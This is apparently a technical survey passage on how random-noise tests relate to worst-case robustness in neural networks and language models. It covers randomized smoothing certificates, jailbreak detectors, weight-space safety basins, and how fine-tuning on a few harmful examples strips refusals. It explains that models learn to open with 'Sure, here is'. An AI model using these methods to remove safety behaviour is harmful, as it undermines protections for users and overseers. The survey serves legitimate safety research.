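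Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces from the whole space down to 1% of its dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was always between 1.00 and 1.10. At 1% of the dimensions, it was 1.04 for both ImageNet networks, 1.05 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 1.10 for one trained on CIFAR-10. These results strongly support √(d/m) down to 1% of the dimensions. They support √d itself less strongly because the test did not go down to one dimension, and 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture is still about 31 dimensions.

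The subspace doesn't have to be random either. One demonstration used only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved around and resized. This subspace had 1/228 of the picture's dimensions, but the attack still changed the label, and the altered picture looked the same as the original.

Boundaries do bend sharply in some directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices through one network's input space in which the boundary is highly curved close to the image, and a slice along two random directions in which it is very far away. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for about 50 directions. A perfectly flat boundary can be reached in only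 one of these directions, because all the others run parallel to it. In the real networks, every search reached a boundary, and the distance grew only slowly. The boundary also curved much more within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random ones, which may be why a formula that assumes gentle curves works so well in random subspaces.

Random noise is more likely to cross a boundary that is close in many directions. If the boundary were at distance r in every direction of a 50-dimensional subspace, random noise in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would reach it at a length of about r√(3,072/50), or 8r, which is still eight times the length of an attack. If it were close in only one direction, the noise would need a length of about 55r. Real boundaries are farther away in some of the 50 directions than in others, so the true figure should be higher than 8r.

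### Average curvature and the steepest direction

Safety can fail at a sharp boundary, but often a loss rises gradually as the perturbation grows. In that case, the gap between random and chosen directions depends on the curvature of the loss.

Training leaves a model near a low point of its loss, where the gradient is close to zero. How fast the loss rises around that point depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian of a model with d weights has d perpendicular eigenvectors, directions along which the loss curves independently, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue, λ. Moving a short distance ρ along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ.

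A random direction has a squared cosine of 1/d, on average, with each eigenvector, so the expected rise is

½ρ² × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d,

which is ½ρ² times the mean eigenvalue. An attacker moves along the steepest eigenvector, which raises the loss by ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. As *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) notes, no other direction of the same length can do worse under this approximation.

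Suppose two hypothetical models both have d = 4,096. Model A has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 4,095 eigenvalues of 1. All 4,096 of Model B's eigenvalues are 10.

| | Mean eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Average rise in loss at ρ = 1 | Worst rise at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.24 | 1,000 | 0.62 | 500 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A is eight times better than B on average but a hundred times worse in the worst case. Sampling more directions would not reveal the problem in practice, because fewer than one random direction in 800 million raises A's loss more than it raises B's.

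The choice between the two measures also affects training. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) compared ways of penalising a model whose loss rises near its current weights. They proved that, for very small perturbations, penalising the average rise favours the solution where the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian have the smallest sum, while penalising the worst rise favours the solution whose largest eigenvalue is lowest. They also showed that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that takes a short step uphill and uses the gradient there, reduces the worst rise when each step uses all the training data and the average rise when each step uses a single example. In a toy problem with four weights, the two versions ended at different solutions.

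In trained networks, the loss tends to curve sharply in a few directions and stay nearly flat in most others. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern of many eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found isolated large eigenvalues in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights and found some very large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downward. Negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones in the mean, so a mean near zero does not show that every direction is flat. These measurements use the loss for predicting ordinary text, so a direction that changes this loss sharply does not necessarily affect refusals.

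Testers often report the mean because it takes little computation to estimate. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) explains that Hutchinson's method, which averages the curvature along random vectors, estimates the sum of the eigenvalues with less computation than finding the largest eigenvalue requires. Finding the largest is now feasible even for very large models. Granziol and Juarev needed little more than two gradient calculations for each step of their method, and used ten steps on the 120-billion-weight model.

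### A ball and a slab

Suppose a tester accepts any perturbation that raises the loss by less than 5. Model B's safe region is then a ball of radius 1. Model A's region extends about 3.2 in most directions but only 0.1 along its steep one, like a larger ball squashed nearly flat.

A more extreme pair of safe regions shows how little a random test can reveal about a region's shape. Both are in 4,096 dimensions and centred on the unperturbed model. The first is a ball of radius 20, so every perturbation shorter than 20 is safe. The second is a slab that extends only 1 unit each way along one direction but without limit along the other 4,095, so a perturbation is safe as long as its component along that one direction is between −1 and 1.

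| Length of random perturbation | Draws that leave the ball | Draws that leave the slab |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | about 1 in 6 billion |
| 19 | 0% | 0.08% |
| 25 | 100% | 1% |
| 64 | 100% | 32% |

At length 10, the slab and the ball both pass any random test that is practical to run, even though the ball is twenty times more robust in the worst case. An attacker who knows the thin direction can leave the slab with a perturbation just longer than 1, while no perturbation of length 20 or less leaves the ball.

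Stronger noise makes the comparison worse. At a noise length of 25, every random draw leaves the ball but only 1% leave the slab, so the tester would conclude that the slab is much safer.

### Using noise to rank models

A random test could still be useful if it ranked models correctly by worst-case robustness. If every boundary is flat, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is always about √d times the worst-case distance, so a model that tolerates twice as much noise also withstands an attack twice as large.

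Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give good evidence for this. For a flat boundary and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each coordinate, the distance to the nearest error is

r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the share of noisy images that the model gets wrong and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area below it. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33. If noise with σ at 0.1 causes 1% errors on a CIFAR-10 picture, the nearest error is therefore at distance 0.23, although the noise itself has a length of about 5.5.

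Ford and colleagues compared the formula with attacks on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images were close to the prediction. Noise tests also revealed some defences that didn't work. A defence can hide the gradient without moving the decision boundary, so gradient attacks fail until someone finds a way round it. A noise test doesn't use the gradient. When Ford and colleagues ran one on several published defences of this kind, none did better than an undefended model.

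If a share μ of images fail under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy images are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure, whatever the shape of the failing region. But passing a noise test doesn't rule out nearby attacks, except under extra conditions, such as when a system averages its own answers over noise.

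Random noise can rank boundaries by distance only if it is strong enough to cause failures. For example, two flat boundaries in 4,096 dimensions might lie at distances 1 and 2. Noise of length 10 almost never crosses either. Noise of length 64 crosses the nearer one 16% of the time and the farther one 2% of the time, which ranks them correctly. But few boundaries are likely to stay flat out to 64 times the length of the shortest attack.

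The units used to measure noise also matter. Suppose two Llama 3 models tolerate random activation changes of the same total length, but one has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and the other 16,384. Under the flat model, the shortest attack on the larger one is half as long, because √d is 128 instead of 64. Measuring noise by its standard deviation per coordinate, as Ford and colleagues do, removes this dependence on dimension.

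Training can also make the two measures rank models differently. In their experiments, training on noisy images and adversarial training each improved both kinds of robustness, but noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary more. Rice and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, where the noise-trained model did better on average but far worse under attack. Training a model to pass a noise test therefore makes that test a worse predictor of how the model will perform under attack.

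The order reversed by a wider margin on MNIST. Ford and colleagues tested a well-known adversarially trained model that resists small changes to each pixel. It classified 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. The adversarially trained model appears to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

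A noise test can also miss the nearest error when there are many ways to fail. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues measured how often noise caused the model to label it "miniature poodle", and used that rate to predict the distance to the nearest such error as 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

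The flat model looks least convincing for the weights of language models. If the boundary were flat, the distance to it would vary widely from one random line to another. One line in twenty would cross it within about 0.5 r√d, and another one in twenty would not cross it until about 16 r√d. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found instead that different random directions gave nearly identical results, with scores holding steady up to a certain distance and then collapsing. A ball-shaped region would produce this pattern, but a ball with a few directions in which the boundary is much closer would give almost the same results. Two language models that tolerate the same amount of random weight noise could therefore differ greatly in the size of the smallest deliberate change that would make them unsafe.

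## When an average does limit the worst case

A model that passes a noise test may still fail on an input very close to the one tested. In a method called randomized smoothing, the tester builds a second model that runs the first repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, and averages the results. The same noise test does limit the worst case for this second model. Two earlier papers had proposed the method for image classifiers with looser guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

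Their smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common label. The same idea works for any score between 0 and 1. Let p be the average score over the noise. If an attacker then makes a change δ, the new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the attacker's change and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p below it. If p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. A change of length σ can then lower the average no further than 0.61, and a change of length 2σ no further than 0.24. The average cannot drop below one half unless the change is longer than 1.28σ. With only two possible answers, the majority answer therefore cannot change within a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

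The bound holds for every direction of δ and every number of dimensions, and it needs no assumptions about the original model.

### Why the average cannot change fast

The noise around the original model forms a cloud of points, and the tester knows only that the score averages p over this cloud. The attacker shifts the centre of the cloud by δ. Given the average of p over the first cloud, the average over the shifted cloud is lowest when the safe points are those that the first cloud covers well and the shifted cloud hardly reaches, and all other points are unsafe.

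The ratio of the two clouds' densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies along δ. The least favourable model is therefore safe on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and unsafe on the other. For a share p of the first cloud to lie on the safe side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Shifting the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves a distance of Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, and the share of the shifted cloud still on the safe side is the bound above. Every other model with the same p is safe on at least that share of the shifted cloud.

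Since this least favourable model could exist, a tester must know more than p about the model being tested to justify a larger radius.

Smoothing works against narrow failures because the added noise nearly always moves the attacker's input out of them. Tests with noise of length 10 could not distinguish the slab from the ball in the previous section, although the slab fails just beyond 1 unit and the ball only beyond 20. This noise has a σ of 0.156 in their 4,096 dimensions. If 100,000 draws are all safe, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ, or about 0.6. This is correct for both shapes, since the smoothed slab fails at a distance of about 1 and the smoothed ball at about 17.

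The certificate is far too conservative for the ball, and more testing barely helps. Ten million clean draws would raise the radius only to 4.8σ, or 0.75, so in practice certificates stop at around 4σ. The noise has a length of σ√d, so the certified radius is at most about 4/√d of the noise length, which is a sixteenth in 4,096 dimensions and about a hundredth for an ImageNet photograph.

Smoothing has given useful guarantees for images. Cohen and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 by taking its most common answer across many noisy copies of each photograph. They proved that the smoothed model classified 49% of ImageNet photographs correctly under any change of length up to 0.5. No other certified defence had done this at that scale. A change of length 1.0 could turn one colour value from black to full brightness, or alter a hundred of them by a tenth of the range. Certified accuracy was 37%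 for changes up to 1.0 and 12% for changes up to 3.0. Guarantees against larger changes need stronger noise, which also makes photographs harder to recognise. The best noise level for changes up to 0.5 gave 67% accuracy on unattacked photographs, and the best one for changes up to 3.0 gave 44%. Certifying one photograph took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2026) point out that a smoothed model can only be as good as the original model is under noise. Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifier on noisy pictures first, because an ordinary classifier isn't trained on such pictures and may not recognise them.

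### A guarantee for fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues, who measured how Qwen2.5-7B responds to random weight noise, apply the same bound to weights. The cloud is centred on the original model, δ is the weight change from fine-tuning, and p is the average benchmark score over noisy copies. They conclude that the size of the region that is safe under noise limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including hostile fine-tuning. The mathematics is sound, since the bound applies to any score between 0 and 1, but the size of the guaranteed region is a problem.

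Their worked case is refusal of AdvBench requests, with σ at 0.003 and p at 0.9 or more. The guaranteed score stays above one half up to a distance of

0.003 × 1.28 = 0.0038.

The model has about 7.6 billion weights, so the noise is about 0.003 × 87,000, or 260, long. The noise is about 68,000 times longer than the change it protects against.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far real training moves the weights:

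| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (ordinary instructions), small steps | 0.25 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, larger steps | 3.14 | 820 |
| From the pre-trained model to the chat model | 25.98 | 6,800 |
| From the chat model to its long-context version | 152.06 | 40,000 |

None of these falls inside the guaranteed region, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their table gives the region's radius as 0.01 instead of 0.0038, but at a distance of 0.01 the formula guarantees a score of only 2%. Even the conflicting noise scale of 0.03 in their appendix would put the radius at only 0.038, about half the distance of the shortest run. (The larger value is also hard to believe, because their own measurements have the model's coding score at zero by a scale of 0.006.)

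Better testing would not be enough to cover the AdvBench run at the present noise scale of 0.003, because the tester would have to show that fewer than one noisy answer in 10¹²⁰ is unsafe. Covering the run would instead require a model that still scores 0.9 at a noise scale of 0.055, which is about 18 times as large.

Chen and colleagues reply that the guaranteed region is only a lower limit on how far the weights can safely move. They argue that leaving the region does damage only in the worst direction, and that ordinary fine-tuning can safely go much further because it does not move in that direction. This is a fair answer for a developer who adds a new skill to a model and wants to know whether refusals will survive, but it doesn't help someone defending against an attacker, who has every reason to look for a bad direction. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a direct test of whether limiting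 distance helps. The experimenters trained a model on harmful examples while holding its weights within a fixed distance of the original. Between steps 60 and 600, measured harmfulness rose sharply although the distance hardly changed, because the weights had moved to other harmful settings at the same distance.

The guarantee also applies only to the average score of the fine-tuned model with noise added to its weights, and developers do not normally add noise before they release a model. The fine-tuned model without noise could score lower. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once and using that single noisy copy, which they found gives similar results to averaging over many. However, their proof for a single copy requires a limit on how fast the unsmoothed score can change as the weights change. A score that counts refusals changes in jumps, so it may have no such limit. Someone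 who downloads the weights to remove the refusals will also leave the noise out. The guarantee makes most sense for a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and runs them on its own machines, where it could add the noise itself.

### From failures under noise to failures nearby

The failure rate under noise also puts an upper limit on how far a typical noisy point is from a failure. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality from the previous section to argue that errors under noise and attacks are two forms of the same problem. If a share μ of noisy points fail, the inequality implies that at least half of the noisy points are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. As in the smoothing bound, a flat boundary is the extreme case, because it keeps noisy points farthest from failure for a given failure rate.

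The result applies only to the noisy points, and the original point at the centre of the cloud can be much further from a failure. In the earlier example of a ball of radius 20 in 4,096 dimensions, noise with a σ of 0.305 added to the centre has a typical length of 19.5, and about 1% of draws land outside the ball. A typical noisy point is then only 0.5 from the edge, within the inequality's limit of 0.71, while the centre is 20 away. With a flat boundary and the same failure rate, the centre and the typical noisy point would both be 0.71 away.

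Ford and colleagues checked the inequality on five image classifiers by running a 200-step PGD attack on each of 1,000 noisy versions of every test picture. The median distances to an error were close to the theoretical limit, so these classifiers were already nearly as robust around noisy pictures as their error rates allowed. To make them much more robust there, a developer has to make errors under noise extremely rare. By their calculation, keeping errors more than 5 units away under noise with σ = 0.6 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Training on noise does not come near that rate. Their CIFAR-10 classifier trained with noise at σ = 0.15 got 99.9% of noisy training pictures right but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

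The inequality implies that if 10% of noisy copies of a language model comply with a particular harmful request when σ is 0.003, then at least half of all the copies are within 0.0038 of a set of weights that complies. This distance equals the guaranteed radius above because both come from the case of a flat boundary. The average over copies is safe up to that distance, but a developer who draws the noise once and releases the result is releasing a single copy, and a typical copy has a failure at least that close.

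### Certificates for text

Tokens are discrete, so smoothing for text hides or replaces them at random instead of adding numerical noise. The size of an attack is the number of tokens the attacker changes.

Many of the researchers who applied smoothing to weights also worked on this problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify safety detectors, which are language models that read a prompt and score how likely it is to be harmful. In the simplest version, the system hides each token with probability β and averages the detector's score over many such copies. If an attacker has changed k tokens, there is a probability β^k that the system hides all of them. In that case the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Even if the attacker wins in every other case, the average score is at least

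p − (1 − β^k).

When the system replaces tokens with random others instead of hiding them, the guarantee for the same p is usually at least as strong.

On 50 harmful AdvBench requests, with a tenth of the tokens replaced at random, a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o was still guaranteed to flag the request after an average of 2.02 token substitutions. That may be about as much as this kind of guarantee can offer for short requests, because the researchers estimated by hand that someone could change an average of 2.12 tokens before a request stopped being harmful.

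The average was higher, at 6.41 substitutions, for a detector based on Llama-3-8B in a setting that imitates suffix attacks. The system kept the first ten tokens of the request fixed, added padding at the end, and randomly replaced a quarter of the remaining tokens. The figure counts substitutions inside that padded region and does not cover suffixes of arbitrary length. The suffixes in the same paper's attacks are 20 tokens long.

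These radii also depend on a very low alarm threshold, 0.000046. With β at 0.1 and a perfect p of 1, the guaranteed score is 0.01 after two changes and 0.0001 after four, and both still count as detections. In the suffix setting, with a quarter of the tokens hidden, the threshold caps the certified radius at seven, because the guaranteed score is 0.00006 after seven changes and 0.000015 after eight. Hiding tokens gave an average radius of 6.57, close to that cap. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the whole-prompt results for six test configurations with a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero.

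The threshold was set by checking harmless prompts, and this check is not an independent estimate of the detector's false-alarm rate. Running the detector would also take a lot of computation, because at a score of 0.000046, a system that examined 100,000 altered copies of a prompt would still find no sign of harm about 1% of the time.

Attacks on the smoothed systems give an upper limit on their worst-case robustness. The paper's strongest attack reduced refusals to 0% for most of the fixed defences tested, but Llama-3-8B with random token replacement still refused 82% of the time. The researchers think this figure is too high because the randomness interfered with the attacker's search, which missed many successful attacks. The true worst case is somewhere between the guarantee, which covers only a few tokens, and this probably optimistic attack result.

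Other text certificates involve similar trade-offs. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a fixed number of the prompt's meaningful tokens, chosen at random, and drops the rest. If an attacker has changed 2 tokens out of 50 and the system keeps 10, it has a 64% chance of keeping neither changed token. If it keeps 25, the chance is 24%. Keeping fewer tokens therefore gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less text for the classifier to use, and keeping all of them gives no guarantee.

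SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that scrambles random characters in several copies of a prompt, came with a certificate that holds only if an attack always stops working once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) requires only that the attack stops working with high probability, which is more believable. Both certificates cover only attacks that are fragile in this way, and an attacker may be able to write one that isn't.

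Some results called certificates cover only random changes. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, typing errors or formatting changes will move a model's output by less than a stated amount. Part of that amount is a systematic shift caused by the noise, and they reduce it by subtracting a correction. This is useful for a company worried about careless users, but it is a most-case result in the terms used here and does not limit what a deliberately written prompt can do.

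### Training a model to resist noise

If the guaranteed radius grows with the amount of noise a model tolerates, developers could try to train models that tolerate more. Chen and colleagues tested this with a training method they call the GO optimizer. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient for the noisy weights and uses that gradient to update the original ones. They trained a 127-million-weight GPT-2 this way and compared it with versions trained with AdamW (a standard method), sharpness-aware minimization, and continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random noise.

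They then fine-tuned each model on new material and measured how much worse it became at predicting its original training text. The table gives the loss on that text (lower is better) for models fine-tuned on mathematics.

| Training method | Undisturbed | Random noise, length 394 | Fine-tuned, distance 1.1 | Fine-tuned, distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 4.27 | 7.64 |
| Sharpness-aware (strong setting) | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.19 | 5.88 |
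| Continuous dropout (weak setting) | 3.06 | 4.97 | 4.25 | 11.79 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.29 | 4.57 |

GO did best under noise and after the longest fine-tuning, though it slightly reduced undisturbed performance. Sharpness-aware minimization, which targets the steepest direction instead of the average one, did better after short fine-tuning. This pattern held for fine-tuning on both program code and web text. Sharpness-aware minimization also needs twice as much computation per step.

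Chen and colleagues conclude that resistance to noise reliably predicts resistance to fine-tuning, and that damage from noise is an upper limit on damage from benign fine-tuning. Their figures don't fully support either claim. Continuous dropout tolerated noise much better than AdamW but lost far more in fine-tuning. If the units in their table are right, the noise also moved the weights about a hundred times as far as the fine-tuning did. At equal distances, fine-tuning did far more damage than noise, as one would expect if training moves the weights in directions the model is sensitive to.

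The experiment shows that a small model trained with weight noise can forget less during later fine-tuning on ordinary material. In a longer training run, the GO model's loss on its original text rose from 2.97 to 3.37 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, while the AdamW model's rose from 2.94 to 3.49. But this GPT-2 had no safety training, so it had no refusals to lose, and nobody fine-tuned it maliciously. Chen and colleagues list as open questions whether the safe region becomes easier or harder to enlarge as models grow, and whether the method's side effects stay harmless. They hope to try it on models with 7 billion weights.

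## Weights: safety basins and fine-tuning

A chat model with random noise added to its weights usually keeps refusing harmful requests until the noise reaches a certain size, when its refusals collapse almost at once. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the region before the collapse the safety basin. The paper reports a basin around each of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Vicuna, a Mistral model, and Meta's LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. Two of the four were then fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, and both lost most of their refusals.

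### Mapping the basin

To map a model's safety, Peng and colleagues chose a random direction in weight space and moved the model along it in small steps. They first rescaled the direction layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is Gaussian noise for layer i, and θᵢ is that layer's weights. The perturbed model has weights θ + αd̂, so an α of 0.1 changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their norm. Without the rescaling, noise that is negligible in a layer with large weights could ruin one with small weights.

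At each step the model responded to the first 80 requests in AdvBench, and a keyword filter counted the refusals. The filter counts gibberish as a successful attack, and LLaMA2 wrote gibberish at α = ±0.5. But at α = −0.25 in the same direction, it fluently answered a harmful request that the original model refused, and its fluency on ordinary questions suffered only beyond about 0.4. Scoring the responses with a judge model gave a basin of similar shape. Some models outside the basin therefore still work but no longer refuse, and those farther out no longer work at all.

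Larger models have wider basins. Peng and colleagues found this in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2, and Chen and colleagues found it in the Qwen2.5 family. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion one, and the half-billion one barely had a basin.

Weight noise can also make a model safer. Peng and colleagues took six published jailbreak prompts for LLaMA2, four of which worked on the original model, and found that some slightly perturbed copies resisted the prompts much better. A computed prompt exploits a narrow weakness in one set of weights, and a small random change to those weights can remove it. They warn that an attacker could respond by writing prompts that work on several perturbed copies at once.

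### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues condensed each map into a single number, VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). If S(α) is the attack success rate at noise level α, the score is

VISAGE = E[100 − S(α)], with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

A model that complied with 10% of harmful requests at every noise level would score 90. Peng and colleagues stop at a noise level of 0.5 because the models break down completely beyond it. They average over three random directions because eight gave nearly the same result.

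The published formula for VISAGE includes the condition S < 100, which seems to exclude any perturbed model that complies with every request. Suppose two models refuse every request inside their basins and none outside, and one basin extends to α = 0.1 while the other extends to 0.4. An average over the whole range gives them scores of 20 and 80. If fully compliant models are excluded, both score 100 despite the difference in width. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work, which fits excluding those models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it as a measure of the basin's volume, which fits averaging over the whole range. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires knowing which average the experimenters took.

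The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the prompt cut the score of the older Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.11 to 20.78 without changing the weights. A role-play prompt that ordered Vicuna to obey without question raised its score by about four points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that VISAGE measures a fixed property of the weights.

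### Ten harmful examples

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, going through each set five times. The table shows attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

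On the shorter list of 80 requests, ten examples took LLaMA2 to 90% and Vicuna to 95%, and a hundred took both to 100%. (Mixing in an equal number of safe examples kept both models' rates below 2%.)

Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning before anyone fine-tunes the model. Their evidence is thin. They scored four models but fine-tuned only two, and chance alone would rank two models correctly half the time. The two models were already in the same order by attack success rate before fine-tuning (0.2% and 2.5%), so the experiment does not show that VISAGE adds any information. The differences after fine-tuning are also small. With 520 requests, the four-point gap after fine-tuning on ten examples is about two standard errors, without counting variation between training runs.

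The scores are not very stable. Elsewhere in the same paper, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 77.37 with its default system prompt, while LLaMA2 still scores 85.32, which makes the gap between the models about 8 points instead of 12.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* makes a stronger version of the claim, that models with higher VISAGE scores need more harmful data before their alignment breaks. The table gives this some support, since LLaMA2 needed fifty examples to reach the same level as Vicuna did with ten. But this difference offers little protection against an attacker, who can easily find forty more examples.

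Peng and colleagues mention a reason to expect a weak link between noise and fine-tuning. The path that a model takes during fine-tuning lies in a very small part of weight space, and a random direction is nearly at right angles to it. They therefore plotted the path along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, rather than along random directions. VISAGE, however, averages over random directions.

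### Three landscapes at equal length

Chen and colleagues compared random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions, scaling each to the same length to make the results comparable. The table summarises their results for Qwen2.5-7B on refusals, general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Direction of movement | Refusals | Other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Hold over a wide range, then collapse | Hold, then collapse |
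| Worst direction found by search | Gone at the smallest step tested | Gone at the smallest step tested |
| Fine-tuning on data like the original | Much as in a random direction | Much as in a random direction |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | Hold over a narrower range | Hold over a narrower range |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data (AdvBench, ten steps) | Collapse quickly | Much as in a random direction |

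In the worst-case landscape, performance fell to its lowest level at the first step for every model and skill that Chen and colleagues tested. The experiment therefore shows that a short damaging change exists, but not how short it can be. It also reveals little about misuse, because the search found a direction that destroys all the skills at once, and someone who wants help with a crime has no use for a model that can no longer write. The worst case that matters for misuse is the lowest safety score among changes that leave the model capable. Harmful fine-tuning approximates that case more closely than the worst-case direction does.

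Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights very little. In Chen and colleagues' run on harmful data, they moved a distance of only 0.071, about 1/3,500 of the basin's radius of about 251. At these distances the fine-tuned model is still deep inside the basin as mapped with random noise, although Peng and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging a model out of its safety basin.

The two distances are compatible because the noise is spread over billions of directions. At the edge of the basin, the component of the noise along any one fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.003. The harmful run moved the weights 0.071 in a single direction, about 24 times that standard deviation, so a random test at the edge of the basin barely covers the direction that fine-tuning takes.

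Chen and colleagues list each run's distance without its safety score, so readers cannot tell how many refusals the model had lost at a distance of 0.071. They also trained and tested the model on AdvBench, which probably makes the collapse look sharper than it would on unfamiliar requests. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by training on harmful examples from a different dataset, and their models still lost most of their refusals.

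### Why refusals go and other skills stay

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) explains the loss of refusals through Fisher curvature, which measures how fast a model's output probabilities change as its weights move. For a small change to the weights, the departure from the original refusal behaviour is approximately

½ × (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …),

where λᵢ is the curvature along the i-th direction and cᵢ is how far the weights have moved along it. Large damage needs both a steep direction and a training run that moves along it.

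Suppose a model's refusals have a curvature of 10,000 along one direction in weight space and are flat along all others. A fine-tuning run that moves the weights 0.07 in the steep direction changes refusals by 24.5 in arbitrary units. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves the weights about 0.003 in that direction and changes refusals by 0.045, less than 1/500 as much. If the model's mathematical ability is flat along that direction, the fine-tuning run doesn't affect it.

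Training on harmful replies moves the weights in steep directions because each step follows the gradient of the loss on those replies. The quickest way to lower that loss is to change how the model begins its replies. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen soon learned to open with "Sure, here is". After that opening, the model can rely on the language and knowledge it already has. A harmful answer needs fluent prose and correct facts as much as a harmless one does, so this training does not push the weights towards losing either.

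Chen and colleagues found the same split with training data that contained no harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues computed gradients for this flawed code and for a matching set of secure code, then moved Qwen's weights along each gradient. Qwen kept its general knowledge over a similar range in both directions, but it stopped refusing harmful requests much sooner in the direction of the flawed code.

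### What later papers infer from the basin

Two later papers draw different conclusions from maps like these. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that the basin is narrow. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version to get an "alignment direction", and obtained harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful data. They then measured how far they could move each model before its safety fell below a threshold:

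| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

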